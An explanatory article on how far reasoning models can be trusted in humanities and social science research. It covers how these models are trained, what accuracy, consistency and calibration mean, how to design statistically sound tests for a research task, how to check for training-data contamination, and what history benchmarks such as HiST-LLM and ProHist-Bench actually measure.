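# Reliability of reasoning models for humanities and social science research

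## What reasoning models are and what it means to trust one in research

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI released an early example, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 a few months later. By late November 2026, newer models had long overtaken both. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into a composite index, on which the leaders were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 65 points, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

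Historians, philosophers and social scientists now use reasoning models in their research. Whether they should depends on the task and on what they mean by trusting a model with it.

### From question to answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An ordinary chatbot starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first produces a reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of tokens, then a marker that closes the trace, then the answer.

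Write q for the question, r for a trace and a for an answer. The chance of getting answer a is

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

where the sum runs over all the traces the model might write. A user who asks once sees a single draw from this distribution. If the trace comes out differently tomorrow, the answer may too. The formula also shows that the trace feeds into the answer, but nothing in it guarantees that the trace is a true account of what settled the answer.

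Some models give researchers little control over how output is sampled. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 always writes a trace, and that Anthropic tells users to leave out temperature, the setting that normally controls how random the choice of token is. Because the model always writes a trace, researchers also can't compare its results with and without reasoning.

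Most current models can also use tools. The model writes a search query in a fixed format, a program outside the model runs it, and the program adds the retrieved pages to the text the model continues from. A wrong answer can then come from the model or the search engine, or arise because nobody has digitised the relevant archive. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 28 disciplines, describes this problem in geography and planning research, where it is hard to tell whether the reasoning comes from the model or the system around it once maps, databases and simulations are attached.

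### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers make a reasoning model by applying reinforcement learning to a model that already predicts text well. The model attempts a problem repeatedly, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For many reasoning tasks, a program can score the attempts. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these "verifiable rewards" are one reason the method became central to o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

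DeepSeek-R1's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt at a problem with the whole group of attempts. For example, if the answer to a competition problem is 408 and two of the model's eight attempts end in 408, those two receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0. The method subtracts the group's mean reward (0.25) from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation (0.43). The correct attempts get about +1.73, and the software makes their tokens more likely. The wrong ones get about −0.58, and their tokens become less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

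The score depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that made two mistakes and reached 408 by luck gets the same +1.73 as one with no mistakes. Developers can score individual steps instead, but then a person or an automated system has to judge them.

Mathematics suits this because a program can compare two numbers, and code suits it because a program can run other code against tests. Now ask why the French monarchy fell in 1792. There is no string to compare the answer with, and historians who know the evidence equally well will disagree. The substitutes are all worse:

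- Treat the most common answer among the model's own attempts as the correct one. The researchers behind *SARL* (2026) left a method of this kind out of their open-ended tests, because it assumes a consensus that may not exist.
- Train a second model on human preferences and use it to hand out rewards. With no ground truth to refer to, such a model cannot tell an invented but plausible step from a valid one by the text alone, and it picks up the biases of the people whose preferences it learned, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains.
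- Write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and score against that. This has brought consistent gains in medical and scientific question answering. On a contested historical question, though, whoever writes the rubric has to take a side or else reward only the form of the argument.

According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), research on reinforcement learning for reasoning has mostly trained and evaluated models on tasks whose answers are easy to check. A high score in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of skill in source criticism. Some of the skill may well carry over, but researchers need to measure how much.

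How easily an answer can be checked varies within disciplines as well as between them. A solution to a historical cipher is easy to check because a wrong key usually produces gibberish. UNIAN's *Нейромережа GPT-6.2 Astra за 22 хвилини розгадала історичну таємницю 200-річної давнини*, a Ukrainian news report, credits GPT-6 Astra with breaking a Napoleonic cipher in six hours and Claude Fable 5.1 with reading a seventeenth-century one in 44 minutes. These results are better evidence that models can solve ciphers than that they can explain the fall of a monarchy.

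### What researchers use the models for

Finding sources is the use of reasoning models that gets press coverage. A model with web search can follow a name through catalogues, footnotes and finding aids. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 Astra solves a historical sketchbook puzzle* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra proposed an artist for an anonymous 1808 sketchbook this way.

Transcription is probably a more common use. Emilien Arnaud, a historian at Princeton, used generative AI to transcribe scans of the *Bulletin de la Convention Nationale*, the official journal of France's revolutionary assembly, so that he could analyse the text as data. Historians had not yet worked through the journal systematically, according to *Extracting Data From the Bulletin de la Convention Nationale*, from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities.

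Social scientists also use models to code texts, which means assigning each text a category or a score. For one dataset in the survey by Ferdinan and colleagues, models scored how hostile or friendly pairs of countries were, based on 44,706 news articles.

Models also assess arguments. In a test built on Swiss law exams, a judge model (a language model that scores other models' answers) graded long legal arguments, and its grades had a correlation of 0.70 with those of three human experts. That correlation is respectable but leaves about half of the variation in the experts' grades unexplained.

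Finally, researchers use models to simulate people. They prompt a model to answer a questionnaire as a person of a given age and background would, or to vote as a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

An error does different harm in each of these tasks. A false lead in a search wastes an afternoon, while a skewed code affects the data for all 44,706 articles and the regression that uses them.

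### Four things that "reliable" can mean

People who call a model reliable may mean that it is accurate, consistent from run to run, calibrated, or right for reasons that will still hold in new cases. A model can have any one of these qualities without the others. The examples below are invented, but they describe ordinary situations.

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match the answer key, which is the set of answers or expert judgments used to score the model. Consistency is agreement between repeated runs on the same question. The death warrant of Charles I is dated 29 January 1648 because the English year then began on 25 March, but in modern reckoning the year is 1649. A model that copies the year as written will enter 1648 in the database on every run, which is consistent but wrong.

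A model's answers can also change between runs while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model assigns a hundred undated letters to decades and gets eighty right on Monday and eighty right on Tuesday, but not the same eighty. The dataset has changed, so a colleague who tries to reproduce Monday's table will fail. Taking the majority answer over many runs helps when the errors vary like this, but not when the model repeats the same error, as with Charles I.

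A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose a model transcribes 10,000 names from parish registers, gets 95% of them right, and reports 99% confidence in each. That accuracy may be good enough for many purposes, but the historian will expect 100 errors when there are 500, and can't use the confidence scores to find them because every name has the same score. Even a perfectly calibrated model can be useless, for example if it guesses at random on four-option questions and reports 25% confidence each time.

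There is some evidence that reasoning models in particular are overconfident. Ferdinan and colleagues cite a study that found "systematic overconfidence" in reasoning-tuned models when they diagnosed complex infections, a task that calls for flexible judgment under uncertainty. Historical research differs from diagnosis, but it also involves working from incomplete evidence.

The hardest property to establish is being right for reasons that also apply to new cases. A model asked whether the Donation of Constantine, the decree by which the emperor supposedly gave the pope authority over the western empire, is genuine will answer that it is a forgery. Lorenzo Valla argued this in 1440, partly because the text contains words that no chancery of Constantine's time would have used, and many books have repeated his verdict since. The model may have reasoned as Valla did, or it may have memorized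 the verdict. Questions about famous forgeries can't distinguish the two, because either kind of model would be accurate, consistent, and confident with good cause. The difference matters when a historian uploads an unpublished charter with the same sort of anachronism, which only a model that can do the philology will notice.

In other fields, reasoning models have reached correct answers through faulty reasoning, which an accuracy score does not reveal. In one medical study that Ferdinan and colleagues describe, a model reached 95% accuracy while 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. They also report work on legal contracts in which models reached correct conclusions by adding assumptions that the text did not support.

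### Behavioural and internal evidence

Behavioural evidence comes from testing a model and observing its outputs, without examining its internals. Anyone who can send the model questions can collect it, so it is the only kind most researchers will ever gather themselves. It establishes accuracy, consistency and calibration fairly directly, since all three are properties of outputs, provided that the test cases resemble the real ones. It can also provide evidence about the model's reasons. A researcher could remove the title from the Donation and disguise the names, or plant Valla's anachronisms in an invented charter, and see whether the verdict depends on the document's language or its fame. But such a test covers only the variations that somebody thought of. The trace is also behavioural evidence, because it is part of the output.

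Internal evidence comes from a model's weights and from its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a particular text. Researchers train simple classifiers to read properties off the activations, or copy activations from one run into another to see how the output changes. In the case of the Donation, they might find out whether the verdict depends on the suspicious words or on the model having recognised the document. Such evidence can help explain why a model gave an answer, which a list of correct answers cannot do, but testing is still needed to find out how often its verdicts are right.

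A more practical obstacle is that internal evidence requires access to the model's weights. TecAdmin lists all the major releases of November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, as closed-weight models, which outsiders cannot download. DeepSeek-R1 is open, so a historian can have it examined, but few would now choose it for research. An explanation of how an old open model dates a charter is at best a hint about how a new closed one does.

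### What anyone has tested so far

In the broadest overview, Ferdinan and colleagues surveyed the literature on reasoning models in the 28 disciplines that the European Research Council uses to sort grant applications. They scored each discipline from 0 to 3 on its resources for developing such models (training datasets and methods) and for evaluating them (benchmarks and specialised models). The humanities and social sciences had the lowest averages, 1.94 for development and 1.6 for evaluation, compared with 2.36 and 2.32 in the physical sciences and engineering. Both averages for the humanities and social sciences fell to 1.5 when they counted only publicly available resources.

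The team awarded one point for one to three published works, two points for four to six, and three for more than six. A discipline with seven bad benchmarks would therefore get the full three points for benchmarks. These scores measure how much researchers have built, not whether any of it tests the right thing.

The survey's notes on each discipline are more useful than the scores. The survey found reasoning models "largely untested" in history and archaeology, with no systematic comparison of prompting with and without step-by-step reasoning. It found no systematic evaluation at all in philosophy. In literary studies, asking for explicit reasoning often made models perform worse. In one benchmark on judging creative writing, it lowered accuracy to 72%, and the best performer was Claude 3.7 without reasoning. Nobody has explained this satisfactorily, but it should at least discourage the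 assumption that more reasoning means a better reading.

Another common complaint across the disciplines is that most studies score only the final answer and don't examine the reasoning. Law is a partial exception because some tests grade the intermediate steps, but most papers on law and politics report differences in accuracy without a significance test. In the study of cultures and arts, datasets rarely include reasoning steps that a human has verified. Other language models wrote most of the steps, so a high score may only show that a model's output resembles theirs.

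The survey has gaps of its own. It counted ordinary language models given a step-by-step prompt as reasoning models, a wider definition than the one used here. In crowded disciplines it concentrated on the most cited papers, which tends to favour older papers and therefore older models. Its list of history benchmarks also omits at least one, ProHist-Bench. "Largely untested" fairly describes what the survey found, but doesn't prove that no other tests exist.

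Earlier evidence is even thinner. *Bridging Technology and Humanities* (Gu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with o1-preview in seven areas, from Cherokee translation to art education. R1 gave more detailed explanations, and o1-preview was slightly more accurate on logic questions. The comparisons in psychometrics and health policy used three prompts each. A model that is right half the time has a one-in-eight chance of answering all three correctly, so those parts of the study could not have established much even about these models, which are now out of date.

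The companies publish far more test results than this, mostly about other kinds of work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the best model in the world for scientists, citing tests of scientific work in a computer terminal and of interpreting biological data. Its other headline results concern office documents, code, finance and legal assignments. These results don't show whether Astra can date a charter, so a historian who wants to know will have to test it on charters.

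## Designing a test for a particular research task

In a hypothetical example, a historian has transcribed 4,000 letters in which poor people in Essex asked parish officials for money between 1800 and 1834. She wants a reasoning model to extract information from them. To test whether she can trust it with this work, she needs a specific claim that states the task, the material, the tolerable error and the use of the output. The claim might be that, given a transcribed letter from this collection, the model records the sum the writer asks for, or records that the letter names none, and gets at most 5% of letters wrong. The results would go into a table of the median request in each year.

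She should first decide how she will use the results, because that determines how much error she can tolerate. A few scattered errors barely move a median. But suppose she also wants to know whether writers mentioned illness more often over time. The true share rises from 20% of letters in the 1810s to 25% in the 1820s. The model codes the 1810s perfectly but misses a fifth of the mentions in the 1820s. The measured share is then 20% in both decades, so the rise disappears even though the model coded 95% of the 1820s letters correctly.

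If she only wants the model to pick out letters about illness for her to read, a false alarm takes a minute of her time, but she may never learn of a letter the model missed, so she should set a strict limit on misses and a loose one on false alarms.

### What counts as a right answer

The sum of money has one checkable answer, because it is either in the letter or it isn't. But "£1 5s." and "25s." are the same amount, and a program that compares the two strings will count one as an error. This is a common risk. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching.

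Identifying the writer's main reason for asking (illness, old age, lack of work) takes judgment, but trained readers will mostly agree once they have written down what each category means. The answer key can therefore be expert consensus, which two historians reach by labeling the letters separately and then discussing any they disagree on. They should keep their original labels as well as the agreed ones, because the letters they first labeled differently are harder to classify, and a mistake on one of these is weaker evidence that the model is unreliable.

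Competent readers may disagree about whether a letter is deferential or defiant, even after discussing it. If three historians split two to one and the answer key records only the majority view, a model that gives the minority answer loses a point even though one of the historians agrees with it. A fairer test would measure whether the model disagrees with the historians more than they disagree with one another. Agreement between experts can be low even in office work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks, expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

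### Construct validity and the Humanities Index

Whether a published score can replace a test designed for the task depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

Artificial Analysis' *Humanities Index* looked like exactly the number a historian needs. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led it with a score of 53. The score was the average of four benchmarks:

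- GDPval-AA v2, a version of OpenAI's test with tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations by taking the sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picking the mainly digital jobs with the largest total wages in each. That is not a method likely to turn up many historians.
- τ²-Bench Telecom, which simulates technical support for telephone customers.
- AA-LCR, a test of reading long documents. It has 100 questions on sets of documents that average about 100,000 tokens, and Artificial Analysis (2025) gives comparing financial figures across company reports as one of its scenarios.
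- AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, which supplied questions on history, literature, philosophy, politics and religion.

Only one of the four, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), covers the humanities at all, and it tests recall. Its questions have a single short answer, such as a name or a date. One example is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology (Carl Ginet). A model could answer this correctly and still be very bad at judging whether the thought experiment works. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

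Averaging makes the problem worse because it can hide differences between models. Suppose one model scores 60, 95, 70 and 15 on the four benchmarks, in the order above, and another scores 60, 65, 70 and 45. Both get an index of 60, although the first is better at telephone support and the second knows far more about the humanities.

Social scientists have long experience with this problem, since they often measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their standard checks to language models. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should not (discriminant validity). The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model:

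score on test j = λⱼ × ability + errorⱼ

The loading λⱼ measures how strongly test j depends on the ability. If all variables are standardized and errors are independent, the correlation between two tests of the same ability is the product of their loadings. Two tests of source criticism with loadings of 0.8 should therefore correlate at about 0.64 across models. If either correlates just as strongly with a test of telephone support, it is probably measuring general competence or the ability to follow instructions.

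Some evidence suggests that general ability is not always a good guide to factual reliability. Jackson and colleagues compared their factual reliability scores with Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index and found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on general ability but badly on factual reliability. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did badly on general ability but well on factual reliability. Newer models have replaced all three, but the result is a good reason to look at the components of a composite score separately. Artificial Analysis itself suggested that individual results may be more informative for a specific use.

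The index could have helped the historian draw up a shortlist of models, but it didn't measure how often any of them would misread a pauper's letter. She also couldn't have relied on it for long, because neither the company's list of *Capability Indices* from August 2026 nor the *Capability Indexes Methodology* from November includes it. The November document is more useful to economists. Its Economics Index gives 30% of its weight to knowledge of economics and none to telephone support, although it contains nothing about any particular economist's data.

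### Choosing the items

The historian should number all 4,000 letters and have a computer draw 200 at random. Letters already printed in a scholarly edition are the most convenient to test on, but they are a bad choice because editors tend to leave out the dull, torn letters that fill the archive. If the 1830s matter to her argument and only a few letters survive from that decade, she can draw extra ones from it and weight the results to match the decade's true share of the archive.

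Few benchmarks rely entirely on random sampling. Bean and colleagues found that 7.0% did, while 12.3% used only data that was readily available. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. To illustrate the problem with using readily available data, they cite AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle numbers that are harder to work with.

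She should write the answer key before she sees any output from the model, since a tired reader can accept a confident wrong answer. She also needs a separate set of perhaps 40 letters for developing her instructions. If she uses the test letters for this, she will unintentionally overestimate the model's accuracy. Suppose she tries ten wordings on the same 100 test letters and all ten are truly 85% accurate. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 90% by luck alone. In practice the errors will overlap, which will make the overestimate smaller but won't eliminate it.

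A scholar designing a test also has to decide how much of it to publish. Jackson and colleagues released only 10% of their 6,000 questions, to keep the rest out of training data. The University of Basel's RISE group put all the data, prompts, answer keys and scoring scripts for its benchmark of historical documents on GitHub, according to its *two new papers on llm benchmarking for humanities tasks*. Other scholars can therefore check the work, but anyone collecting training data can also copy the answers. A sensible compromise for a single project is to publish the scripts and a small sample, and hold back the other letters and their answers until the study is over. She should also check whether the company that runs the model is allowed to train on what she sends it.

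Finally, she should record when each text first became available online and compare that with the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The date of writing doesn't matter here, because a letter from 1822 that nobody digitised until last month is new to the model. A letter printed in a Victorian edition is probably already in its training data.

### How many items are enough

If a model gets 90 letters out of 100 right, its accuracy on the whole collection could easily be some way from 90%. The Wilson interval gives a reasonable range. With p for the observed share correct, n for the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

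[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.9 and n = 100, this comes to (0.919 ± 0.062) / 1.038, or about 83% to 94%. Another model that scored 86% on a similar test might well be better.

| Items | Correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Going from 100 items to 400 takes four times the work and roughly halves the width.

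A perfect score on 60 items is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. After a perfect score, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, so she would need about 300 letters without a mistake to show an error rate below 1%.

The historian claimed that the model gets at most 5% wrong. With three errors in 200 letters, the upper end of the interval is 4.3%, which supports the claim. With five errors, it is 5.7%, which is too high to support the claim even though the observed rate is only 2.5%.

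All of this assumes the letters are independent, which they may not be. If her 100 letters come from ten people who wrote ten each, a model that can't follow one person's spelling will fail on all ten of that person's letters. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of letters per writer and ρ is the correlation between errors on letters by the same writer. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 100 letters provide about as much information as 27 independent letters.

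Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the published benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Repeating, rewording and setting traps

Since answers can change from run to run, she should run each letter through the model several times, say five. Jackson and colleagues ran their test ten times on a sample of models and the overall score hardly changed, which is why they publish results from a single run. A single run is enough to rank models, but a historian also needs to know how many individual answers change.

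Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists two ways of scoring repeated runs that together help distinguish consistent errors from random ones. Pass@1 is the average success rate over all attempts, while pass^5 counts a task only if all five attempts succeed. If one model always gets the same 90 letters right and the same ten wrong, and another has a 90% chance of getting each letter right in every run, both have a pass@1 of 90%. The first model's pass^5 is also 90%, but the second's is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Majority voting would help only the second model. The first needs better instructions for whatever those ten letters have in common.

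Repeats don't enlarge the sample, by the way. Two hundred letters run five times are still 200 letters.

Next she should write three or four versions of the instructions that mean the same thing to her, run them all and report how much the results vary. For example, "What sum does the writer request?" and "How much money is the writer asking for?" should give the same results. Bean and colleagues recommend such variations because language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, a weakness that exams designed for people rarely test.

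She can also change details that shouldn't matter. Suppose she has the model code 200 letters for illness, then changes the writer's name from Hannah to Thomas, with the pronouns to match, and has it code them again. Nine answers change, and in eight of them the model finds illness only in the woman's version. Some answers would have changed between runs anyway, but those changes should go in both directions about equally. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 4% of the time. That is enough reason to investigate further before she publishes anything about women and illness.

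The researcher should also change details that affect the answer. If she changes "five shillings" in a letter to "fifteen", the model's answer must change to match. A model that ignored the letter and always gave the usual sum for the period would pass every test that changed only irrelevant details.

The last kind of trap is a question with no answer. Many letters never name a sum, but a model may supply one anyway. If the researcher includes 30 such letters and the model makes up no sums, the rate at which it makes them up could still be as high as about 10% (by the rule of three, 3/n), so 30 is a bare minimum.

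A related problem is the question that has an answer the model doesn't know. Ordinary accuracy rewards guessing here, because a guess might be right and an admission of ignorance never is. Jackson and colleagues told models to answer only if they were confident, and scored them with an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all the questions. Subtracting that from 39% gives an index of roughly −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36% right but had the highest index of the 36 models, 4.8, because it guessed less. A model that refused every question would score 0 and come fourth, which is an obvious flaw in the index that its designers admit.

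A historian can set her own penalty for wrong entries. If a wrong entry does k times as much harm as a right one does good, an entry is worth having only when its probability of being right is greater than k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k = 1, but k = 3 seems more realistic for a false figure that could end up in print, and it raises the threshold to 75%.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It makes a model perform better on the test than it will on new material. Reusing old test data makes contamination more likely, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks or from human exams, much of which has been online for years.

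The effect of overlap between a test and the model's training data depends on what is being tested. In a test of factual recall, the facts are supposed to be in the training data, and the concern is that the test questions and their answers are there too. In a test of reading, even the source text is a problem, because a model trained on a famous letter may be able to answer questions about it without using the copy provided.

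An outsider can look for contamination by comparing a model's results on old and new material. If the model gets 88 of 100 published letters right and 76 of 100 unpublished ones, the gap is 12 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 23. Memorization would explain the gap, but so would editors' tendency to print the clearer letters. The gap is strong evidence of contamination only if the two sets are equally hard. Jackson and colleagues addressed this in their own test by choosing public questions on which models scored about the same as on the full set. If a later model does noticeably better on the public questions, leakage will be the natural explanation. Comparing questions by date would work less well for their test, since fewer than 2% of the questions they could date became answerable in 2025.

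For a single project, altering the text is a better check. A historian can take a published letter, change the request from five shillings to seven, and ask the model how much the writer requested. If the model answers five, it is probably drawing on the published version from its training data. She can also give it the first half of the letter and ask for the second. If it continues the letter word for word, the letter was in the training data. Failing to do so is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can be influenced by a text it can't recite.

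People with access to a model's probabilities can also check whether it assigns a higher probability to the test questions in their published order than in a shuffled one, as it would if it had trained on the file. Companies that offer closed models usually don't give outsiders the probabilities needed for this check.

### Could a shared benchmark do the job?

In *BenCSSmark*, a position paper from a French project to build language models, Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues (2026) propose collecting tests from real social science research and requiring developers to evaluate their models on them. This would save a great deal of labour. They argue that developers improve what benchmarks measure, and that benchmarks measure very little social science. Computer scientists have concentrated on tasks with commercial uses, such as detecting sentiment and hate speech. Social scientists label excellent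 datasets for a single study, then leave them where computer scientists are unlikely to find them.

The team has gathered 27 datasets, all in French. In one, the model must find pledges of reform among 28,215 sentences from party programmes. In others, it must spot political prophecies in radio opinion pieces or unattributed quotations in newspapers going back to 1945. For material it labelled itself, the team kept each annotator's decision alongside the agreed one, so that a model's answers can be compared with the spread of human opinion. The datasets are also labelled by period, discipline and type of task. A researcher could use these labels to find the results closest to her own problem, which would be much more useful to her than an average that includes unrelated tasks such as telephone support.

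The diagnosis seems right, but the remedy is more doubtful, and the team raises some of the objections itself. Newspaper copyright and personal data have kept the benchmark closed, which protects it from contamination but prevents outsiders from running it or checking the labels. More than half of the datasets had only one annotator. Chatelain and colleagues defend these as the work of experts, which is fair, but when the model and the expert disagree, there is no second expert to consult. Individual judgments are available for only five of the 27 datasets.

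The paper also claims that training on such tasks would probably make models better at social science, and perhaps better in general, but it offers no experiment to support this. If developers trained on the datasets, the scores would rise and become weaker evidence of how well models do other tasks. The team worries about this too, and about researchers drifting towards questions that have a benchmark.

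But the biggest difficulty comes from the team's best argument, that social scientists need special categories. Their example is Annina Claesson, who studied messages to politicians and built her own classifier because no existing tool could separate hateful messages from merely critical or supportive ones. If categories are that particular, success with Claesson's is only modest evidence of success with another scholar's, and the historian in Essex would still have to label her 200 letters.

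## What history benchmarks measure

Published history benchmarks give very different scores to nearly the same models. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 13 out of 100 on questions about China's imperial examinations. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) gave its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 96.6% on Poland's school-leaving exam in history. The newer model is probably better, but hardly by that much. To interpret these scores, a historian has to know the questions and how answers were graded.

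### HiST-LLM and recall without sources

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on the Seshat Global History Databank. Historians, archaeologists and research assistants have been compiling this database since 2011. It describes more than 600 past societies, mostly from between the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution. Each question names a society, a period and a characteristic, such as writing. The model must classify the characteristic as present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent. "Inferred" means that scholars rely on indirect evidence because direct evidence is thin.

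The models scored between 33.6% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 46% (GPT-4 Turbo), where guessing would give 25%. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each of the four answers. Suppose "present" is correct for 70 questions out of 100 and each of the other three answers is correct for ten. A model that always answers "present" has an ordinary accuracy of 70%, but its balanced accuracy is (100 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 25%. The ranking also depends on the measure. Llama-3.1-70B had a slightly higher ordinary accuracy (53.2%) than GPT-4 Turbo (53.0%), according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*.

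GPT-4 Turbo had scored 95.8% on the high-school world history questions in MMLU, a general multiple-choice benchmark. Those questions also have four options, so the format can't explain the difference. The difference probably comes from the material, since many textbooks and websites repeat high-school history, while the evidence about an early society in the Chuuk Islands may fill only a few specialist publications. The more advanced models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa.

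The models' difficulty does not seem to come only from separating evidence from inference. Dolan (2025), in *AI models struggle with expert-level global history knowledge*, reported that GPT-4 Turbo got 63.2% in a simpler version with two answers, "present" and "absent", where guessing gives 50%. That is 26% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, compared with 28% in the four-answer version, so GPT-4 Turbo did no better relative to guessing when the distinction was removed.

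Hauser and colleagues concluded that the models fell short of expert comprehension, but as Trzoss and colleagues point out, they had no human scores for comparison. A specialist in medieval Iceland might do badly on questions about Cambodia. The answer key also has limits, since most of the sources are in English and experts had reviewed only 14,000 of the 36,000 data points. The team expects such reviews to change fewer than 5% of data points, too few to account for the low scores.

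The result is also old, and none of the seven models tested was a reasoning model. The Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute that led the study, said it looked forward to testing newer models such as o3, but the Stanford entry still lists only seven models.

The historian Benjamin Breen reached almost the opposite conclusion in his newsletter, Res Obscura. For one of the tests in *The leading AI models are now good historians*, he gave o1 an image of an unusual medical text from eighteenth-century Mexico with no context. He rated o1 the strongest model for historical analysis. The two conclusions are compatible because, as the programmer Willison (2025) pointed out, Breen supplied the documents, while Hauser and colleagues tested what models could recall without any.

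Newer models do very well on some narrow tasks when they are given the source. On the RISE benchmark from Basel, the five best runs at correcting data from eighteenth-century English newspaper pages all scored between 98.5 and 98.8 out of 100. The ranking among these five means little, because two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 in the same week, perhaps with different settings, scored 98.59 and 96.54, a far larger gap than the one between first and fifth place.

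Some benchmarks with "history" in the name are mostly about dates. *HistoryBankQA* (Mandal, Khandelwal and Gupta, 2025) turns dated events from the summary panels beside Wikipedia articles into questions about order and duration. One sample question is how long after the pop single "Happy Happy" the single "Fake & True" came out. Such a test might be useful to a researcher who needs a timeline, but it doesn't show whether a model can tell a forged charter from a real one.

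The historian Dan Cohen failed the questions in his own field on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. He complained that it implicitly defines intelligence as "the ability to provide correct answers to complicated questions". Historians also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and an exam with set questions doesn't test that.

### ProHist-Bench

Gao and colleagues wanted a test closer to research. Their benchmark, ProHist-Bench, covers the *keju*, the examinations that China's emperors used to select officials for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote the 400 questions and reference answers, drawing on 125 archival sources, monographs and articles. The model must explain a term in 90 questions, set out facts in 150, and reason about facts in 120. The other 40 require an essay in the style of an examination candidate of the period.

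The historians also wrote a rubric for each question, with 10,891 criteria in all, or about 27 per question. An expected fact earns 3 points, for example, and an account of scholars' views earns 5. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion and whether it deserves any penalties, such as 5 points for inventing a source. The Rubric Score is

RS = max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points available)

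and the published figures are percentages.

An invented example is the question of why clerks copied candidates' papers in red ink before the examiners read them. (Copying stopped examiners from recognising a candidate's handwriting.) The rubric offers 2 points for a definition, 3 for each of six facts, 4 for reasoning from evidence, 5 for scholars' views and 5 for academic style, for a total of 34. An answer with the definition and three of the facts scores 11/34, or 32%. If it also cites a source that doesn't exist, it loses 5 points and scores 6/34, or 18%. An answer with one correct fact and one invented source would total −2, so it gets 0.

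Scoring this way takes a lot of work, but the easier alternatives did badly. BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer's language is to the reference answer's, gave Llama 4 Scout 72.68 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 72.50. Their rubric scores were 2.72 and 28.14.

That score of 28.14 was the highest among the 18 models in the main results, which leave out the essays. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.2, so these scores don't measure the models on sale in late 2026.

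### What a score of 28 means

A low score can reflect omissions rather than errors, so a score of 28 doesn't mean that 72% of what the model wrote was wrong. The example answer that scored 32% contained no mistakes and lost points only for what it left out. The real answers also seem to have lost points for omissions, since the judge applied every type of penalty at a rate of 5% or less for each of the three top models.

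That could be too favorable to the models. A judge without access to a library will struggle to tell a real local gazetteer from an invented one, and Gao and colleagues report that severe factual errors persist. Still, in the published figures, models lose far more points for omitting material than for inventing it.

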